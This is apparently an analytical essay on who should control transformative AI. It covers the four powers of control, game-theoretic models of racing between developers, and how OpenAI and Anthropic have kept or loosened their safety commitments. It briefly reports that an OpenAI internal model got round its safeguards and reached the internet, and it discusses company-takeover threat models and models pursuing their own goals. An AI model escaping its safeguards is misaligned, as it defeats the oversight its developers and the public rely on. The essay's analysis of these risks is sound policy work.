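# Who should control transformative AI: developers, governments and the ethics of backing the less scrupulous side

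## What it means to control transformative AI, and who could

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes economic and political life about as much as the industrial revolution did. A handful of companies are trying to build it, most prominently OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. They are frontier developers, the companies or state bodies that train the most capable AI models of their day. Whether developers, governments or nobody should hold so much power is partly a question about institutions. It is also an ethical question, because a developer that keeps high standards may lose to one that does not.

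Two neighbouring terms describe what a system can do, whatever its effect on society. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches skilled people across nearly all intellectual work. Superintelligence is far more capable than people at nearly all of it. An AI well short of AGI could still be transformative if enough of the economy ran on it, and an AGI that its makers kept in a locked room would transform nothing for a while. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, likens AI to nuclear weapons, which remade geopolitics, and to the industrial revolution. He expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" if the scaling laws hold for another year or two. (Scaling laws are the observed regularity that models grow more capable as developers spend more computing power on them.)

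ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* objects that the word "superintelligence" lumps together distinct capacities, such as recall, reasoning and sound judgement in unfamiliar situations. This is a fair criticism of the definition but a weaker objection to the worry about superintelligence, since a system could outdo people at AI research and weapons design while remaining poor at other things.

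In the debate about who should control transformative AI, "superintelligence" has an older and much narrower sense than it now has in official American usage. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that, for now, the new term means exactly what the old one did in statute. A chatbot on a government website therefore counts as Super Intelligence under the federal definition.

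### Why control might matter more than with other products

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that a monopoly on AI might escape the limits that other monopolies face. A firm that cornered the market in dishwashers would overcharge its customers, but rivals would eventually copy the design, and a court could break the firm up. She begins with defence. Software developers already rely on AI to find and fix flaws that other AI can discover, and she expects police, auditors and armies to come to depend on AI in the same way.

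The top companies are within a few months of one another, so their products are fairly interchangeable. But if AI systems took over AI research and progress ran ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal thirty months of progress at the old pace. (These figures are illustrative; Cotra gives none.) Rival systems might then be useless as a defence against the leader's, and the police and the army would have to rely on the company for protection from its own product. Or the company could keep the model to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the state.

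This argument depends almost entirely on the speed-up, as Cotra more or less says herself. If AI research does not accelerate much once AI does most of it, a lead of a few months does not grow, and the leader is a very rich company like those that already exist. People inside the industry expect the acceleration. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, warned in November 2026 that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human capabilities, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Wang sees models that outsiders do not, which is a reason to listen to him, but he also works for a company whose value depends on people believing something like this.

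Some more mundane reasons to care who controls AI don't depend on any acceleration. The opinion piece *AI supremacy*, in The Korea Times (2026), focuses on systems that shape what people read, whom they meet and what they buy, and that can draw on their location, messages and biometric data. The ITWeb columnist points out that an unreliable system with too much access and too little oversight can do major harm even if it has no ambitions of its own. Someone who finds Cotra's scenario far-fetched therefore still has reason to ask who holds control, but much less reason to think it urgent which developer comes first.

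### Four powers

"Control of AI" can mean people's ability to make an AI do what they intend, or it can mean which people get to direct it. The second is the subject here, but it depends on the first. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman wrote in November 2026 that something vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control", even if its makers had aligned it perfectly, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. If such a system is beyond human control, deciding who should direct it would not enable anyone to do so.

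Short of that point, control divides into four powers:

1. Owning the developer, which brings a claim on its profits and usually votes on who runs it.
2. Deciding what the developer trains, including the safeguards it builds in and whose instructions the model will follow.
3. Deciding who may use a model and for what, including the choice to keep it in-house.
4. Being able to stop it, whether by halting a training run, blocking a release or withdrawing a model already in use.

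One party need not hold all four, and at OpenAI no one party has. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later acquired a for-profit arm. In 2025, SoftBank led a $40 billion funding round that OpenAI would receive in full only if it restructured by the end of the year. The investors could set that condition, but Fortune reported that the plan needed the approval of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who oversees charities in the state. After discussions with his office and the Delaware attorney general's office, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the for-profit company.

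Bonta's authority came from charity law, which gave him far more direct power over OpenAI's structure than over its training runs, which the company's leadership still controlled. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* recounts that when an internal model got round its safeguards and onto the internet in September 2026, OpenAI itself paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models. So investors supplied the money, a nonprofit sat above the company, and a state official could refuse a reorganisation, but the company decided when to pause training.

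It is unclear whether the US government could have stopped it. On 30 November 2026, Amodei called for Congress to give the government authority to halt the development of dangerous models, which suggests that he thinks it lacks that authority or has it only in doubtful form. A forum post from March 2025, *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, argues instead that the Defense Production Act and laws on the export of technology with military uses would be enough if courts took AGI seriously. The post is weak evidence about the law, because it disclaims legal expertise and takes its list of statutes largely from a chatbot's summary. It is better on informal power, imagining a couple of officials who visit each developer to say that their bosses would like to follow its progress, that nothing about this is official, and that they hope it stays that way. A state could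 gain considerable influence this way without owning shares in the developers or passing a law.

The division also helps in understanding proposals such as the two rules Cotra suggests for a company that pulls ahead. The company would have to offer for sale any model it uses internally, and train its models to obey the law over the company. These rules would reduce its power over use and training respectively, but neither would affect ownership. An outsider would need to check compliance with both, because a chief executive who could secretly train a model to be loyal to himself would keep the power the second rule was meant to remove.

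### The candidates

The parties that could hold these powers are a company, a national government, a group of governments, or several holders who check one another.

Few people argue openly that one company should have sole control of transformative AI. Altman told his staff in October 2026 that it would be terrible for a single company to use AI to eliminate its competitors and take control of the technology, according to Antena 3's *Sam Altman avertizează asupra unui scenariu „îngrozitor” în cursa AI*, a Romanian report that relays an American one. Private ownership in general does have defenders. In *Would you prefer the money-crazed or the power-mad?*, written for the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank in London, Tim Worstall argues that greed runs out once someone has a second yacht, while the appetite for regulating other people does not. This has some force as an argument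 against officious government, but it assumes that the owner of a frontier developer wants money rather than power. In Cotra's scenario the company has the power of a state, and an owner who made their money in business could still want to use that power.

Critics also doubt that companies can judge fairly when their own interests are at stake. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that when Amodei called in September for slower AI development, his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but asks why the industry should regulate itself.

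The forum post on government control makes the plainest case for putting a national government in charge. It argues that fewer developers would mean fewer chances of a reckless release or malicious use, and that governments are typically more patient than corporations. It also warns of power concentrated in a few dangerous hands and a more hostile race between the United States and China, which it considers the two states most likely to take control. The author is undecided. The case depends heavily on which government would be in control. An argument for control by an accountable democracy does not support control by a dictatorship, and it weakens if the democracy's own checks are failing.

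A group of governments could organise control in different ways. Altman's memo reportedly named two outcomes that he could accept. In one, an independent global authority would oversee all developers, somewhat as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities. In the other, a shared global laboratory, more like the European physics laboratory CERN, would do all the research and release all the products. The authority would need only the power to stop and could leave the other three powers with their current holders. The laboratory would hold all four, so someone would need to check it. OpenAI's public position resembles the first outcome. Its *built for broad benefit* calls for an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when needed.

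Control could also be shared among several holders. The Korea Times piece favours this, saying that no single corporation or state should have unilateral control. Some people who want shared control may mean that several rival developers should be at about the same level, so that none can dominate. Cotra thinks a tighter race would leave each developer less slack for making its systems safe, and she doubts that anyone could arrange the balance precisely. Others may mean that the powers over a single developer should be divided, with one party owning it and another able to stop it. This doesn't require a close race, but the party with the power to stop the developer has to know what is going on inside the company and be willing to act.

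Some people reject every candidate for controlling transformative AI. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

### Scruples

Anyone who prefers one candidate because it is more ethical has to say what "more ethical" means. A scruple is a limit that a party keeps even though keeping it means giving up money, speed or power. A company that declines to do something unprofitable has therefore shown nothing about its character. The less scrupulous party in a comparison, which may be a company or a government, keeps fewer or weaker limits. Four kinds of scruple come up in this debate, and a party can be strong in one and weak in another.

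The most discussed scruple is care about safety. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He said that no security incident had prompted it. OpenAI said its pause in September also weakened its competitive position, but that pause followed a breach, and a company with no scruples might have stopped then out of fear of regulators or lawsuits. In both cases, the estimate of what the company sacrificed comes from the company itself.

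A developer can limit whom it sells to and whose money it takes. Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* relays a New Yorker account of an early idea at OpenAI to play governments off against one another for funding. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, described it as a prisoner's dilemma in which not paying would become "kind of dangerous". OpenAI dropped the idea months later, after some employees threatened to quit. The company disputes that anyone took it seriously, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*. If the former employees are right, the staff had more scruples about the idea than the management did, and they prevailed because they were expensive to replace.

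Honesty about promises means keeping public commitments after they become inconvenient, or at least openly admitting to dropping them. In 2025, OpenAI said that its nonprofit would stay in control, ending with the words "That will not change." The promise was potentially costly because so much investment depended on a restructuring. But two attorneys general were watching, and several former employees had signed a letter objecting to the restructuring, so an outsider cannot easily tell how far principle, rather than pressure, led OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control.

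Obeying the law is a scruple when a party could break the law profitably and get away with it. It can conflict with the other three scruples, since a lawful order may require a developer to drop a safety limit or a restriction on customers. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude arose from a conflict of this kind. A government, however, can often change the law it would otherwise have to obey.

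### Late 2026, and the dilemma

In the United States, private companies still hold most of the four powers, but state involvement is growing. Since June an executive order has asked developers to give the government early access to new models, with a central role for the National Security Agency. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) stresses that the scheme is voluntary. In September six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is not a law and appoints no government auditor, and James Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, adds that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. S. Yash Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, counts procurement, export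 controls and national-security vetoes as nationalisation already under way. Trump has since said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, as Alina Maria Stan (2026) reported in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

The companies hold these powers but do not feel free to use them. In *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, Ben Rhodes (2026) writes that AI executives say only the government can slow them down, that the government leaves the pace to the market, and that both point to China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that not building AI may leave it to authoritarian powers and that building it too fast is reckless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he conceded that Anthropic can do more to improve other companies' practices when it leads, but that leading also speeds up the whole field.

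Anyone who believes that the first developer of transformative AI may gain lasting power over everyone else has reason to want the most scrupulous developer to get there first. But keeping scruples means giving up money, speed or power, so a scrupulous developer may lose to a less scrupulous one. If it drops its scruples to get there first, there is less reason, or none, to want it to win.

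## Why the most ethical developer might have to lower its standards to be first

In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher reports that many students, once they grasp the argument that superintelligence could kill everyone, ask why people are still building it. The usual answer, which the essay disputes, is that if we don't build it, they will. At most this is a reason to build AI. A reason to build it less carefully takes a longer argument:

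1. Whoever builds transformative AI first gains lasting control.
2. Care costs speed.
3. Rivals are close enough for the lost speed to decide who is first.
4. The ethical developer would use control better than its rivals would.
5. So the ethical developer should give up some care in order to be first.

Even if the first four claims are true, the fifth does not follow. It also requires that the developer gain more from better odds of being first than it loses by being less careful, and that its rivals not respond by becoming less careful too. Even then, a net benefit would not by itself show that the trade is morally permissible.

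### Two developers, with invented numbers

Suppose a careful developer is racing a less careful rival, and whichever finishes first either causes a catastrophe or ends up in control. With full precautions, the careful developer has a 30% chance of finishing first and a 5% risk of causing a catastrophe if it does. If the rival finishes first, the risk is 20%. The overall risk of catastrophe is then 15.5% (30% of 5% plus 70% of 20%).

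Now the careful developer cuts back its safety work, which doubles its chance of winning to 60% and its own risk to 10%. The overall risk falls to 14%, because the more dangerous rival now wins less often. But if the rival responds by cutting its own safety work until its risk is 30%, and the odds return to 30/70, the overall risk rises to 24%, far higher than at the start.

| | Catastrophe | Careful developer in control | Rival in control |
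|---|---|---|---|
| Full care | 15.5% | 28.5% | 56% |
| Careful developer cuts care | 14% | 54% | 32% |
| Rival cuts care too | 24% | 27% | 49% |

A moderate cut in care can lower the overall risk, even though a large one can raise it. The careful developer reduces that risk by its chance of winning multiplied by its safety margin over the rival, whose risk is 20%. At full care, a 30% chance of winning and a 15-point margin reduce the overall risk by 4.5 points, to 15.5%. After the cut, a 60% chance and a 10-point margin reduce it by 6 points, to 14%. If accepting another five points of risk raised the developer's chance of winning by another thirty points, it would win 90% of the time at a risk of 15%, and the overall risk would be back at 15.5%. If it cut its care to the rival's level, the overall risk would be 20% even if it were certain to win.

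For someone who cares only about avoiding catastrophe, the cut is a bad bet if the chance that the rival responds is above 15%. For someone who thinks the rival's control would be as bad as a catastrophe, the cut remains worthwhile until that chance reaches about 94%, because it nearly doubles the chance that the careful developer ends up in control. Much of the disagreement about racing is probably between people who agree on every probability but differ over how bad it would be for the other side to succeed. If the rival is certain to respond, though, the cut makes matters worse on both views.

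### Short leads and close rivals

Good evidence supports the third premise, that rivals are close. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives each model an aggregate score on its Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, held the top score for about a year. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

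In Epoch's mid-2026 figures, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3, each with an uncertainty range more than ten points wide. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May, performed about as well as a model OpenAI had released five months earlier. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in November lasted about as long as a model typically stays in first place.

The same figures count against the first premise, that being first gives lasting control. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also follow quickly. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. The gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A developer that takes the lead today therefore has weeks before a competitor passes it, and perhaps a few months before anyone can run a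 comparable model without permission.

This kind of index is a limited measure of control. It can't rank unreleased models, and some of the changes at the top may reflect release schedules more than research. More importantly, nobody has yet had the growing lead that Cotra fears once AI does most AI research, so the first premise is a forecast that the present pattern will end. The argument works only if rivals stay close until the finish and then fall far behind. That is possible if research speeds up suddenly, but if it speeds up gradually, the leader may gain a large enough lead to take more care before anyone has lasting control.

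Being first also has disadvantages. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can make firms deploy too early, especially if their technologies are similar. But firms may also hold back to learn from a rival's experiments at the rival's expense, so a developer may benefit from coming second. The argument for lowering standards to be first has to assume that transformative AI will differ from most markets in this respect.

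### How competition lowers care

The rival's response in the invented example was an assumption. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out how much care each team would choose if all the teams were responding to one another. In their model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.

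After that, only the winner's safety matters. A winner with a safety level of 0.8 has an 80% chance of succeeding and a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 minus e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win but runs a greater risk if it does. The trade is more tempting when μ is small, because teams then differ little in capability and a small cut can change which team wins. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to the maximum of 1.

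With two teams, full enmity and μ at 1, that formula gives a safety level of 0.5 and a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, they both choose total safety and the risk disappears.

Better information can raise the risk. For two teams at full enmity, with μ at 2, the risk is zero if they know nothing about capabilities. The formulas give a risk of one in three if each team knows only its own capability, and about 42% if each also knows the other's. When both capabilities are known, the more capable team always wins, but it sets its safety level at the size of its lead divided by e. If it were any more cautious, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake. A leader that is barely ahead therefore takes almost no precautions, which is a mathematical version of the third premise.

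In the model, adding teams can also lower the risk, for instance when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a good deal. The model assumes that there is a single winner and that each team chooses its safety level once. It also treats no team as more ethical than another, since all of them feel the same enmity and each prefers its own success. The model therefore gives a reason to expect teams to take less care, but no reason to prefer that a particular team win.

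### When the least careful developer sets the risk

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a careless developer does no harm if it loses the race. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, the Vanderbilt economist Polborn (2025) assumes instead that every player ends up with a version of the technology, and that the least restricted version determines the risk for everyone. Looser restrictions make a player's technology stronger in the competition that follows, but if any player loosens them past a limit that is unknown in advance, everyone suffers the catastrophe.

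Suppose three developers restrict their systems tightly and a fourth does not. The three become weaker competitors and get no safety in return, because the fourth already determines the risk. Each would do better by loosening its restrictions to match the fourth's. Polborn shows that in any pure-strategy equilibrium, where each player makes one definite choice and none can gain by changing its own, all players choose the same restrictions, even if some fear catastrophe much more than others. The level of restriction they can sustain depends only on the most reckless player, the one that values winning most relative to avoiding catastrophe.

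On this assumption, the careful developer can lower its standards to its rival's level without adding any danger, which makes the case for lowering standards look stronger than it did in the two-developer example. But the most reckless developer is not necessarily the least ethical. A developer convinced that only its own victory will save the world values winning very highly, so its preferences could easily set the level for everyone.

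Only someone who put no value on winning would have no reason to match the others. Polborn's example is Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, who at first thought it better to live under the Nazis than to accept any risk that a bomb would end human life. Compton later agreed to go ahead if the odds of ending human life were below about three in a million.

In Polborn's model, how reckless the players become depends on how much a small advantage improves the chance of winning. When this effect is set low, a player 10% stronger than its only rival wins about 57% of the time. When it is set ten times as high, the same player wins about 95% of the time. If players value winning at a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe, and the risk of catastrophe rises steadily as restrictions loosen, the lowest risk two players can sustain in equilibrium is about 7% on the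 low setting and 42% on the high one. For five players, the figures are about 4% and 32%. Everyone choosing maximum recklessness is also always an equilibrium.

Polborn assumes that loosening restrictions adds no expense. If a stronger system also costs more to develop, as frontier models plainly do, a developer that cares much less about winning than its rivals may keep higher standards than they do. But the argument for lowering standards is addressed to developers that badly want to win.

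### The number of developers

In Polborn's 2025 model, having two competitors is the worst case, at least when nobody values the prize above survival, because slightly loosening safety standards is less likely to win the contest against many rivals than against one. A later model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, has the opposite result. Each firm has limited resources to divide between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they spend more of it on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in "doom".

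Once more than a certain number of firms are competing, all of them keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to do it more harm than good. Wioletta Dziuda of the University of Chicago explained in an account published by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that dropping out doesn't protect a firm from a catastrophe that another firm causes, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

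The two models differ on whether a new, careful developer makes the race safer merely by joining it. Going from two competitors to three lowers the risk in one model and raises it in the other, so it would be unwise to decide whether to found a company based on either.

The Chicago model is more useful on the second premise, that being careful slows a developer down. It assumes that each firm has a fixed budget, so whatever the firm spends on safety it can't spend on speed. But a firm's budget can grow. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, and that they can also reduce the risk when there are few firms, because each can then afford more of both. So a careful developer that needs to move faster might do better to raise money than to cut its safety team, although money often comes with conditions.

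### Whether a rival would slow down too

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. The economists Fudenberg and Koh start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask when two firms that care only about profit would stop.

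In their model, each firm's profit rises as its own technology advances, but every advance at the frontier risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. While the risk is low, each firm prefers to keep advancing, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would be better off holding back but neither has reason to. When the risk is high, each firm prefers to stop if and only if the other does. This is a coordination problem, and much depends on trust. If each firm thinks the other is quite likely to be a "crazy type" that never stops, both race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they might stop at once or race until disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

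A careful developer that visibly lowers its standards to get ahead gives its rival evidence that it won't stop. The two-developer example leaves out this effect. The rival may respond by lowering its own standards, and the two may lose a chance to stop together.

In a later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let firms change speed, pause and resume at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger begins when the leading firm's capabilities outrun it. Firms can race or they can "pace", which means that firms that are level wait for safety research to catch up. Either pattern is stable if neither firm would gain by departing from it. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, both are stable when it is intermediate, and only pacing is stable when it is high. Faster safety research and more patient firms both favour pacing. Hidden capabilities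 make pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. The firms in this model have no scruples, and pacing would be easier if they gave any weight to harm to the rest of society.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information usually raises the danger, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model secrecy does. The models differ in what a team can do with what it learns. In the earlier one, a team that discovers a close rival can only decide, once, how much to reduce its own safety precautions. In the later one, firms can see that a rival has slowed down and slow down in return. Frontier developers release a new model every few months and watch one another closely, so the later model seems closer to present conditions. It may describe the end of the race less well if the first developer to reach transformative AI leaves the others no time to react.

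### The developer that thinks itself safest

David Tan (2025) models that final stretch in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, and his results are much gloomier. Two players decide whether to deploy AGI. The first to deploy takes nearly the whole prize if the system is safe, but a catastrophe would hurt both players equally. A player comparing "I deploy first" with "my rival deploys first" therefore faces the same possible catastrophe either way. Making the catastrophe worse doesn't deter either player, because only the prize and the cost of deploying affect the comparison.

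Tan's conclusion contradicts Fudenberg and Koh's, in which a large enough danger makes firms hold back. Tan's players assume that the rival will deploy if they don't, so they never consider the possibility that both will wait. Anyone who believes that about the other side, whether another company or China, will find Tan's conclusion hard to avoid. But the conclusion depends mostly on that belief, and a rival that would have waited may race because of it.

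Tan then lets a player believe that its own system is safer than its rival's, so the harm from a catastrophe no longer cancels out. The player has an extra reason to go first, equal to that harm multiplied by the difference in safety. In the two-developer example at full care, the difference is 15 percentage points, so the extra reason is worth 15% of the harm. The developers most worried about catastrophe, and about their rivals, therefore have the strongest reason to hurry, which Tan calls the "Saviour's Trap".

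The fourth premise, that the ethical developer would use control better, gives a worried developer a reason to go faster, and usually the developer itself vouches for it. In Tan's reading, Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have each justified going faster by believing that they would be safer than their rivals. At most one of them can be running the safest company. If a developer overestimates its own safety, lowering its standards can raise the overall risk. Suppose the careful developer believes its risk at full care is 5%, but it is really 15%, and lowering its standards raises it to 20%. The overall risk then rises from 18.5% to 20%, although the developer expected it to fall.

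Even an accurate belief about safety would support only part of the premise, because a company could be very good at avoiding an accident without having any particular claim to using power well afterwards.

A developer with better motives would probably still face some pressure to race. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates that pressure into three parts: firms discount the future, they ignore the danger they impose on others, and they compete for the prize. A conscientious developer might correct for the first two, but it would still face the third for as long as it wants to win, whether for its shareholders or for humanity.

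### The "race to the top"

Anthropic replies that a careful company at the frontier can make its rivals more careful, which it calls a "race to the top". If the company develops a safety practice and still sells a leading model, competitors can no longer say that the practice is impossible. Their staff and customers may start to ask for it, and a regulator can cite it as an example. OpenAI had earlier made a related argument in its charter, saying that it needed to stay at the cutting edge because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence over how AGI affects society.

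If this works, it can reduce the overall risk more than cutting care would. In the two-developer example, the rival wins 70% of the time when the careful developer takes full care, so most of the danger comes from the rival. If the careful developer keeps its standards and its example lowers the rival's risk from 20% to 15%, the overall risk falls to 12%, compared with 14% from cutting care. Lowering the rival's risk to just under 18% would be enough to match the 14%.

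The Chicago model gives the idea some formal support. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, if one company can convincingly commit to more safety work and slower progress, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. But Anthropic's version also requires the company to keep up with the leaders, since few competitors would feel much pressure to imitate a company that had fallen behind. A developer that takes less care in order to stay influential weakens the example it wanted its rivals to follow.

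Amodei argues that Anthropic must be at the frontier to "maximize leverage" over safety standards. Tan cites this argument as a case of the Saviour's Trap, because it requires Anthropic to outpace less careful rivals, who can respond by speeding up. Amodei has conceded that Anthropic's lead speeds up the field. In Polborn's model, setting a good example has no effect unless it changes what the most reckless player wants or what it loses by being reckless.

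Another difficulty is that some practices spread more easily than others. A rival loses little by publishing a safety policy or running an extra test before release, and may gain good publicity, but it loses a lot by delaying a model for months. Competitors could copy all the easy practices and no others, and an observer who counted practices would conclude that the race to the top was going well. It would be stronger evidence if a competitor had followed Anthropic in something that made it miss a release date or lose a large customer.

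## What developers have given up and kept under competition

OpenAI and Anthropic were both founded on the argument that someone was going to build AGI, and that it should be someone more careful than the current leader. Their history since then is the closest thing to a test of whether a developer can stay careful while competing.

### Founded to be the safer rival

In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, then probably the strongest AI laboratory in the world, in 2014. When Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI in December 2015, they made it a nonprofit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Altman's email became public years later in Musk's lawsuit against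 OpenAI.

Within two years the founders had the same suspicion about one another. Musk wanted control of a planned for-profit company, and in September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, wrote to him that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever argued that since they all feared Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create one, it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could. Musk left the board a few months later. In 2018 OpenAI published its charter, in which it promised to help a careful rival that comes close to AGI first.

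Freedom from investors was one of the main safeguards OpenAI's founders had, and it lasted a little over three years. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, saying it would need to spend billions of dollars on computing. It capped what investors could earn, but gave up the cap in 2025.

Dario Amodei and his co-founders broke away from OpenAI to start Anthropic in 2021, worried that OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic launched Claude a few months later, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

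This is probably the clearest case of restraint on record, because Anthropic had suffered no breach and no regulator was asking questions. It also shows how little one company's restraint may achieve, since a competitor's product started the boom anyway. Releasing Claude earlier might have started it sooner, or might have gone almost unnoticed.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which consisted mainly of if-then promises, in September 2023. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would put stronger safeguards in place before going further, or stop if it couldn't. PC Gamer quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures.

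Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. In the new text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security strong enough to stop well-resourced states from stealing a model, for example, is now a recommendation for the industry. For models that could take over or greatly speed up the work of top research teams, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations:

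- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor at or near that level can make such an argument. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither situation looks much like the present one. The top position on Epoch AI's index has typically lasted about seven weeks, so it would be hard to find clear evidence that nobody will catch up soon. A single careless competitor would also release Anthropic from its promise to match the careful ones. The most reckless developer therefore has much the same power over everyone's standards as it does in Polborn's model.

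Anthropic's main reason for the change fits the race models. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies "would set the pace" and the more careful ones could no longer do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for, so it loosened its promise before it had to decide whether to pause. In a TIME interview quoted by Futurism, Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone".

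In the post that introduced the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. Its models pass most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. Longer laboratory trials finish only after newer models are out. The US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and no company could meet the highest standard of security without help from governments. Only some of these reasons are about competition, but a developer with no rivals could wait until better tests and better security existed, and Anthropic no longer wanted to promise to wait.

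The timing is somewhat suspicious. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said this was becoming harder to rule out. Crossing it would have obliged the company to set out the most immediate risks of its models pursuing goals of their own, and to explain how it had reduced them. Two weeks later, it replaced the threshold with a more demanding one and dropped the obligation. Anthropic was publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by its models at the time, so it was hardly hiding the issue, but it changed the threshold when it was struggling to show that its models fell below it.

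Anthropic's earlier pledge was never unconditional. The policy always had an escape clause, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the AI governance research group GovAI. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor heading recklessly for global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic has now moved from strict safeguards that it could relax if its rivals were lax to weaker ones that it will strengthen if its rivals strengthen theirs, or if it is clearly ahead.

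Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later partly accepted it. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. If Anthropic admits to high risk in a report but carries on, that will not have the same effect as an actual pause, which would have been a credible warning and might have moved governments to act. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse. They argue that if Anthropic believes only regulation can solve the problem, it should be lobbying harder for it.

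In Anthropic's favour, it did not lower any safeguard already in use, and it now publishes an assessment of its models' overall risk every three to six months. Williams and Freund conclude that honesty about the constraints is better than a commitment the company would not follow. This seems right about February 2026, but it reflects less well on the previous two and a half years, when, as they note, Anthropic let many people believe that a conditional promise was binding.

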